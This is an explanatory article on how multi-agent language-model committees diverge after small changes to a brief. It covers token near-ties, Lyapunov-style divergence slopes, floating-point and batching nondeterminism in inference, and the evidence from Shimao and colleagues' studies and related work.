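# Sensitivity to small changes in multi-agent language-model deliberation

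## How a committee of language models deliberates

A multi-agent committee is a group of language-model agents that exchange messages over several rounds and then produce one decision. Each agent is a separate instance of a language model, a program that continues a text, and all the agents may use the same model. Developers build these committees hoping that the agents will make up for one another's mistakes. But because every agent reads what the others wrote, a trivial difference at the start can lead to a different discussion and sometimes a different decision.

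In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) asked a committee of five agents which design for universal health coverage a national commission should choose under a fiscal cap. Option A is single-payer insurance with global budgets and private supplemental coverage. Option B is a public option alongside private plans, with subsidies. Option C is regulated multi-payer coverage with a mandatory basic package and strict price controls. The agents discussed the options for 20 rounds and then decided. Suppose one copy of the brief opens with "A national commission must choose among three designs" and another with "A national commission has to select one of three designs", and the copies are otherwise identical. They mean the same thing, but the committee could still recommend single-payer on one and the public option on the other. In *Chaotic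 Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) found splits of this kind when they reworded policy briefs without changing their meaning.

### One round of discussion

The protocol of Shimao and colleagues is fairly typical. In each round, the software calls every agent once, in a fixed order. The agent receives its instructions and the brief, then the last 15 arguments, each labeled with the agent that wrote it, and finally a table of each member's most recently stated preferences. With five agents, 15 arguments cover three rounds, so by round 6 the agents no longer see the arguments from round 2. Those arguments can affect the discussion only through the later arguments and preferences that they influenced.

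The agent replies with an argument of at most 110 words and one line in a fixed format. The line contains three numbers, one for each option, which must sum to 1, as well as a confidence from 0 to 100 and two short tags. The three numbers are the agent's preference vector. For example, (0.40, 0.41, 0.19) means that the agent leans very slightly towards option B. A parser, which does not use a language model, extracts the numbers. If the line is malformed, the software tries once to repair it.

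The argument then goes into the transcript, the numbers go into the table, and the next agent reads both. Apart from the brief and the instructions, an agent reads only the committee's own earlier output. Twenty rounds produce 100 messages, or up to 11,000 words of argument, and a difference in any of those messages can affect the agents that speak later.

After the last round each agent casts a private ballot, and a final step, which the protocol assigns to a "clerk", takes the majority. One complete execution, from the first message to this decision, is a run. Averaging the five preference vectors in each round gives a sequence of 20 averages, the run's trajectory, which researchers can compare with the trajectories of other runs. The trajectory and the decision can behave quite differently, as an invented final round shows, in which every agent votes for the option it rates highest:

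| Agent | A: single-payer | B: public option | C: multi-payer | Ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | A |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.19 | A |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | B |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | B |
| Average | 0.362 | 0.440 | 0.198 | A wins, 3 to 2 |

If agent 3 had stated 0.40 for A and 0.41 for B, the averages would have moved by only 0.002 each, and the public option would have won. A large shift in agent 5's numbers, on the other hand, could leave the decision as it was. (The example also has the committee choosing A while its average preference favours B, which majority voting allows.)

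### Tokens, logits and near-ties

For a rewording to change a vote it must first change what some agent writes. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns the scores into a choice. It usually draws a token at random, giving token i the probability

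p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where z(i) is the token's logit, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, while a low one concentrates them on the leading tokens. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, and the usual convention is to take the token with the highest logit every time. This is greedy decoding, and it leaves nothing to chance. (Hosted models do not always keep to it exactly, because rounding in the underlying arithmetic can vary from call to call.)

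Suppose an agent has written "The public option is the more" and the two most likely next tokens are "affordable", with a logit of 12.31, and "flexible", with a logit of 12.30. The difference between the top two logits is called the margin, and here it is 0.01. If only these two tokens could be sampled, "affordable" would be chosen just over half the time at a temperature of 1 and about 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.01. Greedy decoding would always choose "affordable".

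A slightly different brief shifts all the logits a little. If "affordable" drops by 0.008 and "flexible" gains 0.004, the scores become 12.302 and 12.304, and greedy decoding now picks "flexible" every time. At a position with a margin of 5, the same shifts would not have changed the chosen token. Greedy decoding removes chance from the choice of token, but it does not make the output change gradually with the input. The text stays the same until the shift in scores is large enough to cross the margin, and then a different word appears.

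The new word becomes part of the text that the model continues. The agent may well write about premiums and the fiscal cap after "affordable", but about patients' choice of plan after "flexible". The next agent then responds to that message. The difference may not matter. As Shimao and Khern-am-nuai point out, many near-ties fall on unimportant words, and later agents may ignore an altered phrase or repair it. They may also repeat it, or build on it when they next state their preferences. A change of token is therefore necessary, but far from sufficient, for a rewording to change the decision.

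### Sensitive dependence and the Lyapunov exponent

Researchers describe this problem in terms borrowed from the study of weather. Around 1960 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, was running a simplified computer model of the atmosphere and wanted a closer look at part of a simulation. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) reprints his account of what followed. He typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted the machine. About an hour later, it had simulated some two months of weather, and the results looked nothing like the original. The printout had rounded the numbers to three decimal places. According to the American Physical Society, the computer had stored 0.506127, and Lorenz had typed 0.506.

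Lorenz recalled that the differences had doubled about every four days. At that rate an error of 0.000127 takes 12 doublings, or 48 days, to reach 0.52, which is as large as the number itself. This fits his recollection that all resemblance to the first simulation disappeared in the second month.

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, explained the accident mathematically. He called a trajectory stable if any other trajectory that passes close enough to it at one moment stays close to it from then on. He proved that in a bounded system that changes continuously, a trajectory cannot be stable if it keeps returning near its earlier states without ever settling into a repeating pattern. Two states "differing by imperceptible amounts" may in time become very different, which is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. The paper does not use the word "chaos", as Science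 News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* notes; the field took its name from a 1975 paper by Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke.

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. If d(0) is the distance between them at the start and d(t) the distance at time t, then on average

d(t) = d(0)e^(λt).

Small differences between committees grow when the exponent λ is positive and die out when it is negative. For example, two committees with average preference vectors of (0.400, 0.350, 0.250) and (0.407, 0.343, 0.250) start about 0.01 apart. If λ is 0.1 per round, the distance doubles about every seven rounds and reaches 0.01 × e^2, or about 0.074, after 20 rounds. If λ is −0.1, the distance halves about every seven rounds and falls to 0.01 × e^(−2), or about 0.0014, after 20 rounds, when the two committees hold practically the same view.

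In any bounded system, this kind of growth must eventually level off. With λ = 0.5, the formula gives a distance of 220 after 20 rounds, but two preference vectors over three options can be at most √2 (about 1.41) apart, which is the distance between total support for one option and total support for another.

A positive exponent alone does not make a system chaotic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the counterexample of a rule that multiplies a number by a constant greater than 1 at every step. Neighbouring numbers separate exponentially under this rule, but they also grow without bound, and nobody would call that chaotic. The usual definitions also require that trajectories stay within a limited region and that some of them never repeat. Chaos also differs from randomness because a chaotic system follows fixed rules, so the same starting point always leads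 to the same future, while in a random system several things can happen next.

A committee fits this picture only in part. The state in Lorenz's equations changes smoothly, so a small enough difference stays small over any short time. A committee changes in jumps because tokens, table entries and ballots are discrete, so two transcripts can be identical for several messages and then diverge at a single word. A reworded brief is also more than an initial condition. Agents reread the brief at every turn, so the rewording affects all 100 messages, whereas Lorenz's rounding error entered only once. Finally, the Lyapunov exponent strictly describes infinitesimally small differences over unlimited time, but the committee stops after 20 rounds. Shimao and colleagues fit a slope to the logarithm of the average distance between trajectories and call it an empirical Lyapunov exponent. "Divergence slope"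 is a safer name because it describes the measurement without implying that the committee is chaotic.

### Rerun instability, input sensitivity and error

"Unstable" can mean either unrepeatable or sensitive to small changes, and Lorenz's computer was unstable only in the second sense. It would have produced the same simulated weather every time from the same numbers, but it produced different weather when the numbers differed in the fourth decimal place.

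Rerun instability means that repeated runs with identical inputs and settings give different results. Input sensitivity means that results differ between inputs that differ only by a perturbation, a small change that should not matter, such as a rewording that keeps the meaning. To test the health-financing committee for rerun instability, one would submit the same brief 20 times and compare the decisions. To test for input sensitivity, one would submit 20 rewordings of the brief. The results of this second test are easy to interpret only if identical briefs always give identical transcripts. Otherwise, a difference between two wordings might be due to rerun instability, and the experimenter needs many runs of each wording to distinguish the two effects.

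The remedies also differ. Engineers can remove rerun instability with exact replay, which ensures that the same input always reproduces the same transcript. This is useful for auditing a decision afterwards, but Shimao and Khern-am-nuai stress that it does not show what would happen from neighbouring starting points. Under exact replay, a committee could return single-payer every time for one wording and the public option every time for the other.

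A committee can also be unstable under reruns without being sensitive to the wording of its brief. If it ignored the brief and settled every question by a fair draw among the options, its decisions would be as unstable under reruns as possible, but rewording the brief would not change the odds of any outcome.

Instability is also different from inaccuracy. A committee that names Sydney as the capital of Australia in every run, however the question is worded, is completely stable but wrong. When a question has one correct answer, instability does imply some error, because contradictory answers cannot all be right. But policy questions seldom have one correct answer. Shimao and colleagues designed the options in their scenarios to be about equally desirable socially, so wavering between single-payer and a public option is not in itself a mistake. It does show that the committee's recommendation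 depends partly on something other than the merits of the case.

### Three explanations

There are three main views of why, and how far, runs diverge. On the amplification view, which Shimao and colleagues defend, the exchange of messages itself enlarges small differences, so a committee's runs will diverge after a rewording even under exact replay. On the noise view, rounding differences in the computation tip near-ties between tokens, and much of the divergence should disappear once engineers control the arithmetic. On the stabilising view, discussion shrinks differences and draws committees towards an attractor, a state or set of states that a system approaches from many starting points. Those starting points make up the attractor's basin. On this view, the effects of most rewordings should fade as the agents talk, though a committee that starts near the border between two basins could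 still end up at either attractor.

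## The case that deliberation amplifies small differences

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) argue in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (first version titled *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*) that the usual expectation that a group is steadier than its members can fail once the agents start to talk. If five agents judged the health-financing brief separately and made independent errors, many of the errors would cancel out, and their average preference would vary less than half as much as a single agent's. When the agents deliberate, the output of each round becomes part of the input to the next, and this feedback can enlarge differences as well as average them out.

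### How feedback could enlarge a difference

Suppose a rewording raises the committee's average support for single-payer by a small amount x, and the agents who read the resulting messages shift their own support by a times x in the next round. If this continues, the difference after n rounds is aⁿx, and the Lyapunov exponent λ is the natural logarithm of a. No real committee has one fixed value of a, but in this model even a slight overreaction makes the difference grow. With a = 1.1, it grows fivefold in 17 rounds.

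A group of agents can overreact to a small change even when each agent behaves normally. Suppose that after the rewording, one agent brings up the cost of premiums instead of the choice of plan. The next agent responds to the point about cost and rates single-payer slightly higher. A third agent now sees two arguments about cost and a slightly larger lead for single-payer in the table of preferences. It may treat these as separate reasons, although the discussion contains no new facts. Because the agents see only the last 15 arguments, a recurring theme also pushes other themes out of view. In the scenarios Shimao and colleagues tested, shortening the agents' memory of earlier arguments slowed the divergence, which gives this account some support.

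Nothing in this account depends on chance, so trajectories should spread out even under exact replay.

### The average distance and the divergence slope

To compare runs, Shimao and colleagues first reduce each one to its trajectory. With R runs, the average distance between trajectories in round t is

D(t) = 2/(R(R − 1)) × Σ ‖p_i(t) − p_j(t)‖,

where p_i(t) is the average preference vector of run i in round t, the sum covers every pair of runs once, and the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. Twenty runs make 190 pairs. The divergence slope is the slope of the natural logarithm of D(t) over rounds 3 to 20.

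Three invented runs show how this works:

| Run | Average preferences in round 3 | Average preferences in round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | (0.44, 0.33, 0.23) |
| 2 | (0.41, 0.34, 0.25) | (0.47, 0.30, 0.23) |
| 3 | (0.39, 0.36, 0.25) | (0.36, 0.41, 0.23) |

In round 3, runs 1 and 2 differ by 0.01 on each of two options, so the distance between them is √(0.01² + 0.01²), or 0.014. Runs 1 and 3 are also 0.014 apart, and runs 2 and 3 are 0.028 apart. The average is D(3) = 0.019. By round 20 the three distances are 0.042, 0.113 and 0.156, so D(20) = 0.104. The actual method uses all 18 rounds, but from these two alone the slope is (ln 0.104 − ln 0.019)/17, or about 0.10 per round, which means D doubles roughly every seven rounds. Most of the distance in round 20 comes from run 3, which has switched to option B while the others have moved further towards A.

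The slope measures how fast the distance grows, not how large it is. Trajectories that go from 0.001 apart to 0.005 have the same slope as trajectories that go from 0.1 to 0.5, although the smaller gap would matter only in a very close vote. A gap that is already large by round 3 and then stays constant gives a slope of zero. If all the runs are identical, D(t) is zero, so its logarithm is undefined and no slope can be fitted.

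### Decision fragility

Shimao and colleagues also count decisions, because a slope cannot show whether the committee would have decided differently. Decision fragility is one minus the share of variants that lead to the most common decision. If 20 wordings of the brief produce 14 decisions for single-payer, 4 for the public option and 2 for multi-payer, the fragility is 1 − 14/20 = 0.30.

A fragility of 0.60 means that the committee reached its most common decision on only 8 of the 20 wordings. The highest possible fragility is 1 − 7/20 = 0.65, because with three options and 20 wordings, at least one option must be chosen 7 times or more. A committee that ignored the brief and chose one of the three options at random would score roughly 0.55 on average. At 0.60, then, the decisions are as scattered across the wordings as random choices would be, even if the committee always gives the same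 answer to the same wording.

The same calculation works for repeated runs of one brief, and the study's supplement calls the result the flip rate. The flip rate does not necessarily rise or fall with the slope. On an immigration scenario, 20 reruns of a committee without assigned roles had a slope of 0.0317 and a flip rate of zero. A committee with roles had nearly the same slope, 0.0300, across six wordings of that scenario, but two of its six decisions differed from the rest.

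### Reruns through commercial interfaces

Shimao and colleagues ran many of their committees on commercial models through the companies' APIs. They gave each committee the same prompts repeatedly at temperature 0, aiming for 20 runs per condition. The 12 policy scenarios included two each on immigration, health, income support, climate, online speech and AI governance. With four committee designs, they planned 960 runs, of which 953 succeeded.

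The 20 runs of a condition differed from one another. In the health-financing scenario, a committee of identical models without assigned roles had a slope of 0.0221, which corresponds to an increase in distance of about 46 per cent between rounds 3 and 20. In the immigration scenario, IM-01, the committee chooses between a humanitarian rule, a balanced points system and a rule based on deterrence and verification. When the agents had assigned roles in this scenario, the slope was 0.0838 and the distance roughly quadrupled.

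They then repeated IM-01 at seven other temperatures, again with 20 runs each:

| Temperature | Divergence slope | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0838 | 0.45 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0879 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0400 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.0971 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.0618 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.0841 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.0849 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.0822 | 0.40 |

If random token sampling drove the divergence, the slope should rise with temperature. It was 0.0838 at temperature 0 and 0.0822 at 0.7. The decisions also varied about as much at both temperatures, with 9 of 20 runs departing from the most common decision at temperature 0 and 8 of 20 at 0.7. Shimao and colleagues conclude that the instability comes more from the committee's structure than from sampling.

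The comparison does suggest that setting the temperature to 0 would not have helped this committee, but the numbers are rough. At a temperature of 0.0001, a token with a lead of only 0.01 in its logit is practically certain to win, so this setting is almost the same as greedy decoding. The slope was nevertheless less than half the slope at temperature 0. Two nearly equivalent conditions can evidently give quite different slopes when each has 20 runs. The flip rate also had little room to rise, because 0.45 is already close to an even split between two options. (At temperature 0.2 the leading option won only 9 of 20 runs, so all three options must have won at least once.)

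IM-01 is also the most unstable of the 12 scenarios. For committees with roles at temperature 0, the slopes range from 0.0032, on whether developers should release the weights of AI models, to 0.0838 on IM-01. All 12 are positive, but the median is about 0.035, and at that rate the distance does not quite double between rounds 3 and 20. The temperature experiment therefore used the scenario where instability was easiest to find. But the instability does not seem to depend on one company's model. The main committees used GPT-4.1-mini, and four other models had slopes between 0.0509 (GPT-4.1) and 0.1058 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) on IM-01 with roles at temperature 0.

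Shimao and colleagues tested whether the distance in IM-01 really rose over time. They shuffled the order of the rounds within each run and fitted the slope again, repeating this 2,000 times. The observed slope was far above the shuffled ones (p < 0.001), which is good evidence of an upward trend, though not of an exponential one.

An upward trend across reruns also doesn't prove that the committee amplifies anything. The servers can introduce a new rounding difference at every call. If each round only added an independent change to the committee's average, the runs would drift apart in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, which alone would give a fitted slope of about 0.05. Shimao and colleagues accept that reruns are weaker evidence of growth from a small perturbation, and treat them mainly as evidence that committees on commercial models are unreliable in practice.

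### Restarts and rewordings

Two experiments in the supplement come closer to the question of amplification. One restarts a discussion from the middle. Shimao and colleagues took a committee on IM-01, froze its state at a certain round and ran 30 independent continuations from there, at a temperature of 0.7. They repeated this from five different states. Their measure, which they call branching entropy, is

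Γ = H − μ,

where H is the average distance between the continuations over all later rounds, and μ is the distance between them at the moment of the restart. It was positive in all five cases, with a mean of 0.054 and a standard error of 0.008. As a rough guide to its size, two committees are 0.054 apart if one gives about four percentage points more support to option A and four fewer to option B.

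They take the result to mean that the system keeps diverging beyond its initial variation. But the continuations all start from the same state, so μ should be zero, and Γ is then positive whenever the continuations differ at all. At a temperature of 0.7, some difference is almost guaranteed. The experiment shows that a discussion can still develop in different ways from a point partway through, but it cannot show whether early differences are amplified or new ones keep appearing.

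They also report that continuations were more similar within clusters than between them, and infer that the committee has several distinct end states. Grouping trajectories by similarity would tend to produce the same pattern in almost any data, so this finding adds little evidence.

In the other experiment, Shimao and colleagues varied the wording of the IM-01 brief. They prepared six versions: the original, a formal version, a conversational one, a legalistic one, one that recast active policies as passive constraints, and one that replaced key words with near-synonyms (such as "petitioner" for "applicant"). GPT-4o rated how closely each pair matched in meaning, and every pair scored at least 8.5 out of 10. The committee then discussed each version once, at temperature 0. Four versions led to option A, while the conversational and passive ones led to option B.

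The four-to-two split across the six versions of the brief is weak evidence of input sensitivity, because rerun instability alone would produce a split like it. Reruns of the original wording were already split, with 9 of 20 differing from the most common decision. If each run is an independent choice between two options with chances of 55 and 45 per cent, six runs of one unchanged brief would put at least two decisions on each side about 77 per cent of the time. Shimao and colleagues call the split "directional rather than definitive" because there were only six versions, but even that overstates the evidence, since each version ran only once and the model's decision can change between identical runs.

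The slope across the six versions was 0.030, compared with 0.0838 across the reruns. The paper suggests that the gap arises because changing synonyms is a smaller perturbation than the rounding noise on the servers. This is hard to accept because the reworded runs also went through commercial servers, so they would have had rounding noise in addition to the change in wording. With only one run per version, the sample is small and the lower slope may be due to chance.

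### The exact-replay experiment

To separate the effects of wording from those of noise, Shimao and colleagues hosted a committee themselves, running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model with about 7 billion parameters, on a single graphics processor. They used greedy decoding, fixed the random seeds and set the numerical software to run deterministically. When they reran the same 20-round committee, every recorded output was identical.

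They then changed only the text of the scenario, keeping the prompts, parser, voting rule and settings fixed. Each of the 12 scenarios had 20 variants: one canonical wording, 10 rephrasings written by an AI system, and 9 versions that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that each variant kept the same numbers, options, constraints and cases, and asked for the same kind of decision. They ran each variant once with assigned roles on the committee and once without, for a total of 480 runs.

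The committees still diverged. The divergence slope across the variants was positive in nearly every scenario, with or without roles, and the final decision often changed. Fragility was especially high in four scenarios, which concerned the choice between health-financing systems, the form of income support (a universal basic income, targeted cash transfers or a negative income tax), how social platforms should rank posts, and the choice between a carbon tax, cap-and-trade and regulation by sector.

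Shimao and colleagues looked at the rephrasings and the formatting changes separately in the health-financing scenario, and found that the trajectories spread within each group. The formatting result matters because a critic could attribute the spread among the rephrasings to subtle changes in meaning. Formatting changes leave the words alone, so it is much harder to argue that the committee was responding to a real difference between the briefs.

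This experiment is the study's strongest evidence for the amplification view. The noise view cannot explain the result as variation between calls, because there was none.

The discussion may not have caused all of the divergence. Because the agents reread the brief at every turn, a change in formatting may push them in the same direction each time, and a repeated push can move trajectories apart without any feedback. Some of the sensitivity also comes from the model, because decisions varied between wordings even when the agents judged once without discussion, although often less than after full deliberation. Shimao and colleagues therefore describe deliberation as an important amplifier of instability but not its only source. Their evidence under exact replay comes from one small model and from scenarios with deliberately balanced options. Decisions would presumably be less fragile on questions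 where one option was clearly better.

### From a changed token to a changed decision

In a follow-up, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai traced the process inside a single run. Using the same Qwen model, they replayed the health-financing discussion exactly. At a chosen token, they slightly shifted the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers from which it computes its logits, and let it continue with greedy decoding. Because they made the change only once, it resembles Lorenz's rounding error more closely than a reworded brief does.

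The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of the 5,120 trials where the margin was small (11.8 per cent), and in none of the 2,560 trials where it was large. Some trials used displacements as large as the activations, far larger than rounding would cause, so the 11.8 per cent is not an estimate of how often a committee branches in ordinary use. Without the two largest displacement sizes, the text still changed in 142 of 3,840 low-margin trials and in no high-margin ones.

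Shimao and Khern-am-nuai next let 15 of the discussions that had branched at low-margin tokens continue to round 20. All 15 transcripts stayed different from the originals. In four, the change later affected the preferences or the decision, and three committees ended with a different final decision. When they replayed 16 discussions without any displacement, every later message matched the original.

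A single altered token can reverse a committee's decision many messages later, with no other interference. Still, 12 of the 15 committees reached their original decision despite an altered transcript. Because Shimao and Khern-am-nuai selected these cases, the results do not estimate how often committees in general reverse their decisions. The researchers also note that they did not compare the committee with a single agent continuing alone, so the experiment does not show that discussion makes a reversal more likely.

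### From chaos to an index of instability

Shimao and colleagues changed their claim between the two versions of their 2026 study. The title of the first version called the dynamics chaotic. In the second version, they removed the word from the title and described their slopes as "operational instability indices rather than formal proofs of deterministic chaos". They claim there that small perturbations often do not stay small when committees of this kind deliberate, but not that all committees are unstable on all tasks, or with all models and protocols.

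The supplement still uses some of the earlier language. It lists the slopes for the 12 scenarios under the heading "Chaos landscape" and uses the term "empirical Lyapunov exponent", which the main text has mostly replaced with "Lyapunov-style divergence index". The supplement also gives as the main finding that rounding noise on the servers is enough to produce a positive slope when the prompts are identical. The main text instead now opens its results with the exact-replay experiment and presents the commercial reruns as a practical counterpart.

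The revision dropped the mathematical claim of chaos, which positive slopes alone could not have established, and added the causal claim that instability persists without noise. Reruns on commercial servers could not have shown this, but the exact-replay experiment does for the committees it covers. That result still needs an explanation, even if one rejects the word "chaotic".

### Independent evidence

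No independent group appears to have repeated the study. Two of the three original researchers wrote the follow-up and used a very similar committee, so it does not count as a replication. Other researchers have tested related ideas, with mixed results.

Coding agents provide some support for the feedback part of the argument. A single agent working on a long task reads its own earlier output and the results of its actions, so it has a feedback loop even without other agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compares coding agents' repeated attempts at the same task. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at a temperature of 1.0 and 56 at temperature 0. Temperature 0 delayed the split but did not prevent it, and the attempts went on to follow fundamentally different strategies. This makes it plausible that early differences compound,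 and suggests that they can do so without multiple agents.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Southern California, is the closest independent test of interaction. Agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers gave the agents the same strategic persona in different formats. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with a plain version of the persona and 23.0 per cent with a descriptive one, a difference of 75.2 percentage points. Against opponents that followed fixed rules, such as always cooperating, the same change of format made an average difference of 27.1 points.

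Interaction also enlarged the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it by 8.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Ye and colleagues conclude that interaction can amplify or attenuate a difference, depending on the model and the change. The finding supports the weaker claim that feedback can amplify differences, but counts against any general rule that it does. The setting also differs from a policy committee because the agents chose moves instead of exchanging arguments, and when two of them played each other, both had the altered persona.

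Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite the work of Shimao and colleagues in a single line as a study of chaotic regimes but do not repeat it. Ko and Geiping had pairs of agents debate controversial topics for 20 turns and represented each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. When they repeated some of the debates with three different random seeds, the conversations ended in comparable regions. If every small difference kept growing, one would expect the conversations to end far apart. However, the regions are broad and reflect how the agents write as well as what they conclude, so two conversations could end in the same region and still support different decisions.

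## The case that the divergence is computational noise

The noise view holds that runs with identical briefs and settings differ because the servers carry out the same calculation in different ways. If so, better engineering should remove the difference, along with much of the evidence that committees are unstable.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives strong support for this explanation, using one model and no committee. The researchers sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers changed the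 software so that it always added numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. After every addition, the processor rounds the result to fit. Suppose it keeps three significant decimal digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1,012. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the other two fours in the same way, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair again gives 1,000, but the second gives 8, and the total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

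Language models commonly run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which has a precision of a little over two decimal digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (later retitled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*), give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Neighbouring BF16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, more than half of that gap, so adding them first gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If the processor adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when it adds 0.0027. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 16 more binary digits of precision, both orders give the same total. FP32 also rounds, so with other numbers the order can still change the last digits.

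### Why the order changes

A model's logits come from many long sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) divides among its processing units. Servers batch several users' requests to use the GPU efficiently, and the best way to divide the sums depends on the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the batch contains one request, two units share the sum and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). If it contains four, there is enough work for each unit to take whole sums, and it calculates a + b + c + d from left to right. If the numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, and the result of each addition is rounded to three significant figures, the same request would give 1,010 on a quiet server and 1,000 on a busy one.

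A common explanation had been that the order depends on which processing unit finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab quotes Yuan and colleagues saying this and disputes it. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. The programs that compute a model's output do not normally depend on which unit finishes first. A server would therefore repeat its answers exactly if it received exactly the same set of requests, but users cannot control what other users send, so a committee's discussion can depend on how busy the server was.

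The type of GPU can also change a model's output, because software libraries use different programs for different GPUs and the chips' arithmetic units differ. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using greedy decoding and four sets of test questions. In BF16, 31 to 100 per cent of the questions in each set produced different texts on at least two of the GPUs.

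### From a rounding difference to a different word

A rounding difference changes the text only where it exceeds the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. When it answered the same question with a different combination of hardware and batch size, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent.

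Cooper and colleagues measured how often this should happen. Across 2.6 million token positions, the median margin was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, so most choices were safe. But about 1 per cent of positions had a margin below 0.1, and a change of GPU typically shifted the margin by 0.063 in BF16. They estimate the chance that a given token flips as

p = ½ × P(margin < size of the shift),

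averaged over the shifts they observed. The factor of one half is there because only a shift towards the second token can change the choice. The chance of at least one flip in a text of L tokens is then 1 − (1 − p)^L.

For small values, the share of positions with a margin below x was roughly 0.1x. With a shift of 0.063, p is therefore about 0.003, which gives a 27 per cent chance of a flip in 100 tokens and a 96 per cent chance in 1,000. Cooper and colleagues' estimates were typically about 1.5 times the rates they measured, which is close for such a simple formula. Two runs of a 20-round committee on different types of GPU would almost certainly diverge somewhere. If only the batches change, flips are much rarer, because at least 95 per cent of the margins do not move. Even so, up to 25 per cent of the repeated texts differed.

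A single flipped token usually changes the rest of the text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then in batches of varying size. The two outputs for a request often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after that most differed again almost immediately.

### How much changes besides the wording

Different texts can still reach the same answer. Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning, produced diverging texts on over 90 per cent of 500 mathematics problems. But the standard deviation of its accuracy across the configurations was only about 1 percentage point. Some answers may have changed from right to wrong and others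 from wrong to right, cancelling out, but such a small deviation suggests that many of the divergences did not change the answer.

On AIME'24, a harder mathematics test, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy rose to 9.15 points, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. In FP32 the accuracy did not vary at all.

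*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured the effect on coding agents, whose tasks take many steps, using the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. The study combined three models with two control programs and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts. Depending on the combination, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs. A developer who ran each agent once could easily mistake a difference of this size for an improvement.

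Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variance in any of the six combinations of model and control program. For Qwen3-32B with one control program, the standard deviation was 1.4 points at a temperature of 0.6 and 1.8 points at 0. A standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the increase may be due to chance, but a large reduction in all six combinations would have been visible. With the other control program, temperature 0 also lowered the share of tasks that DeepSWE-preview solved, from 31.4 per cent at a temperature of 1.0 to 20.4 per cent.

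These results fit the noise view, but they don't isolate rounding as the cause. The agents also ran tools, whose timing and output can vary between attempts. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with deterministic serving, where any remaining variance would have come from the tools.

### Twenty identical calls

In the supplement to the first version of their committee study, Shimao and colleagues report testing a commercial interface by sending OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini the same prompt 20 times at temperature 0. Both the text and the stated preferences varied in about 40 to 50 per cent of trials.

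If each call has a 40 per cent chance of departing from its most common reply, all five agents would give their most common replies in the first round of only about 8 per cent of runs (0.6⁵). Two runs would therefore rarely match for even one round.

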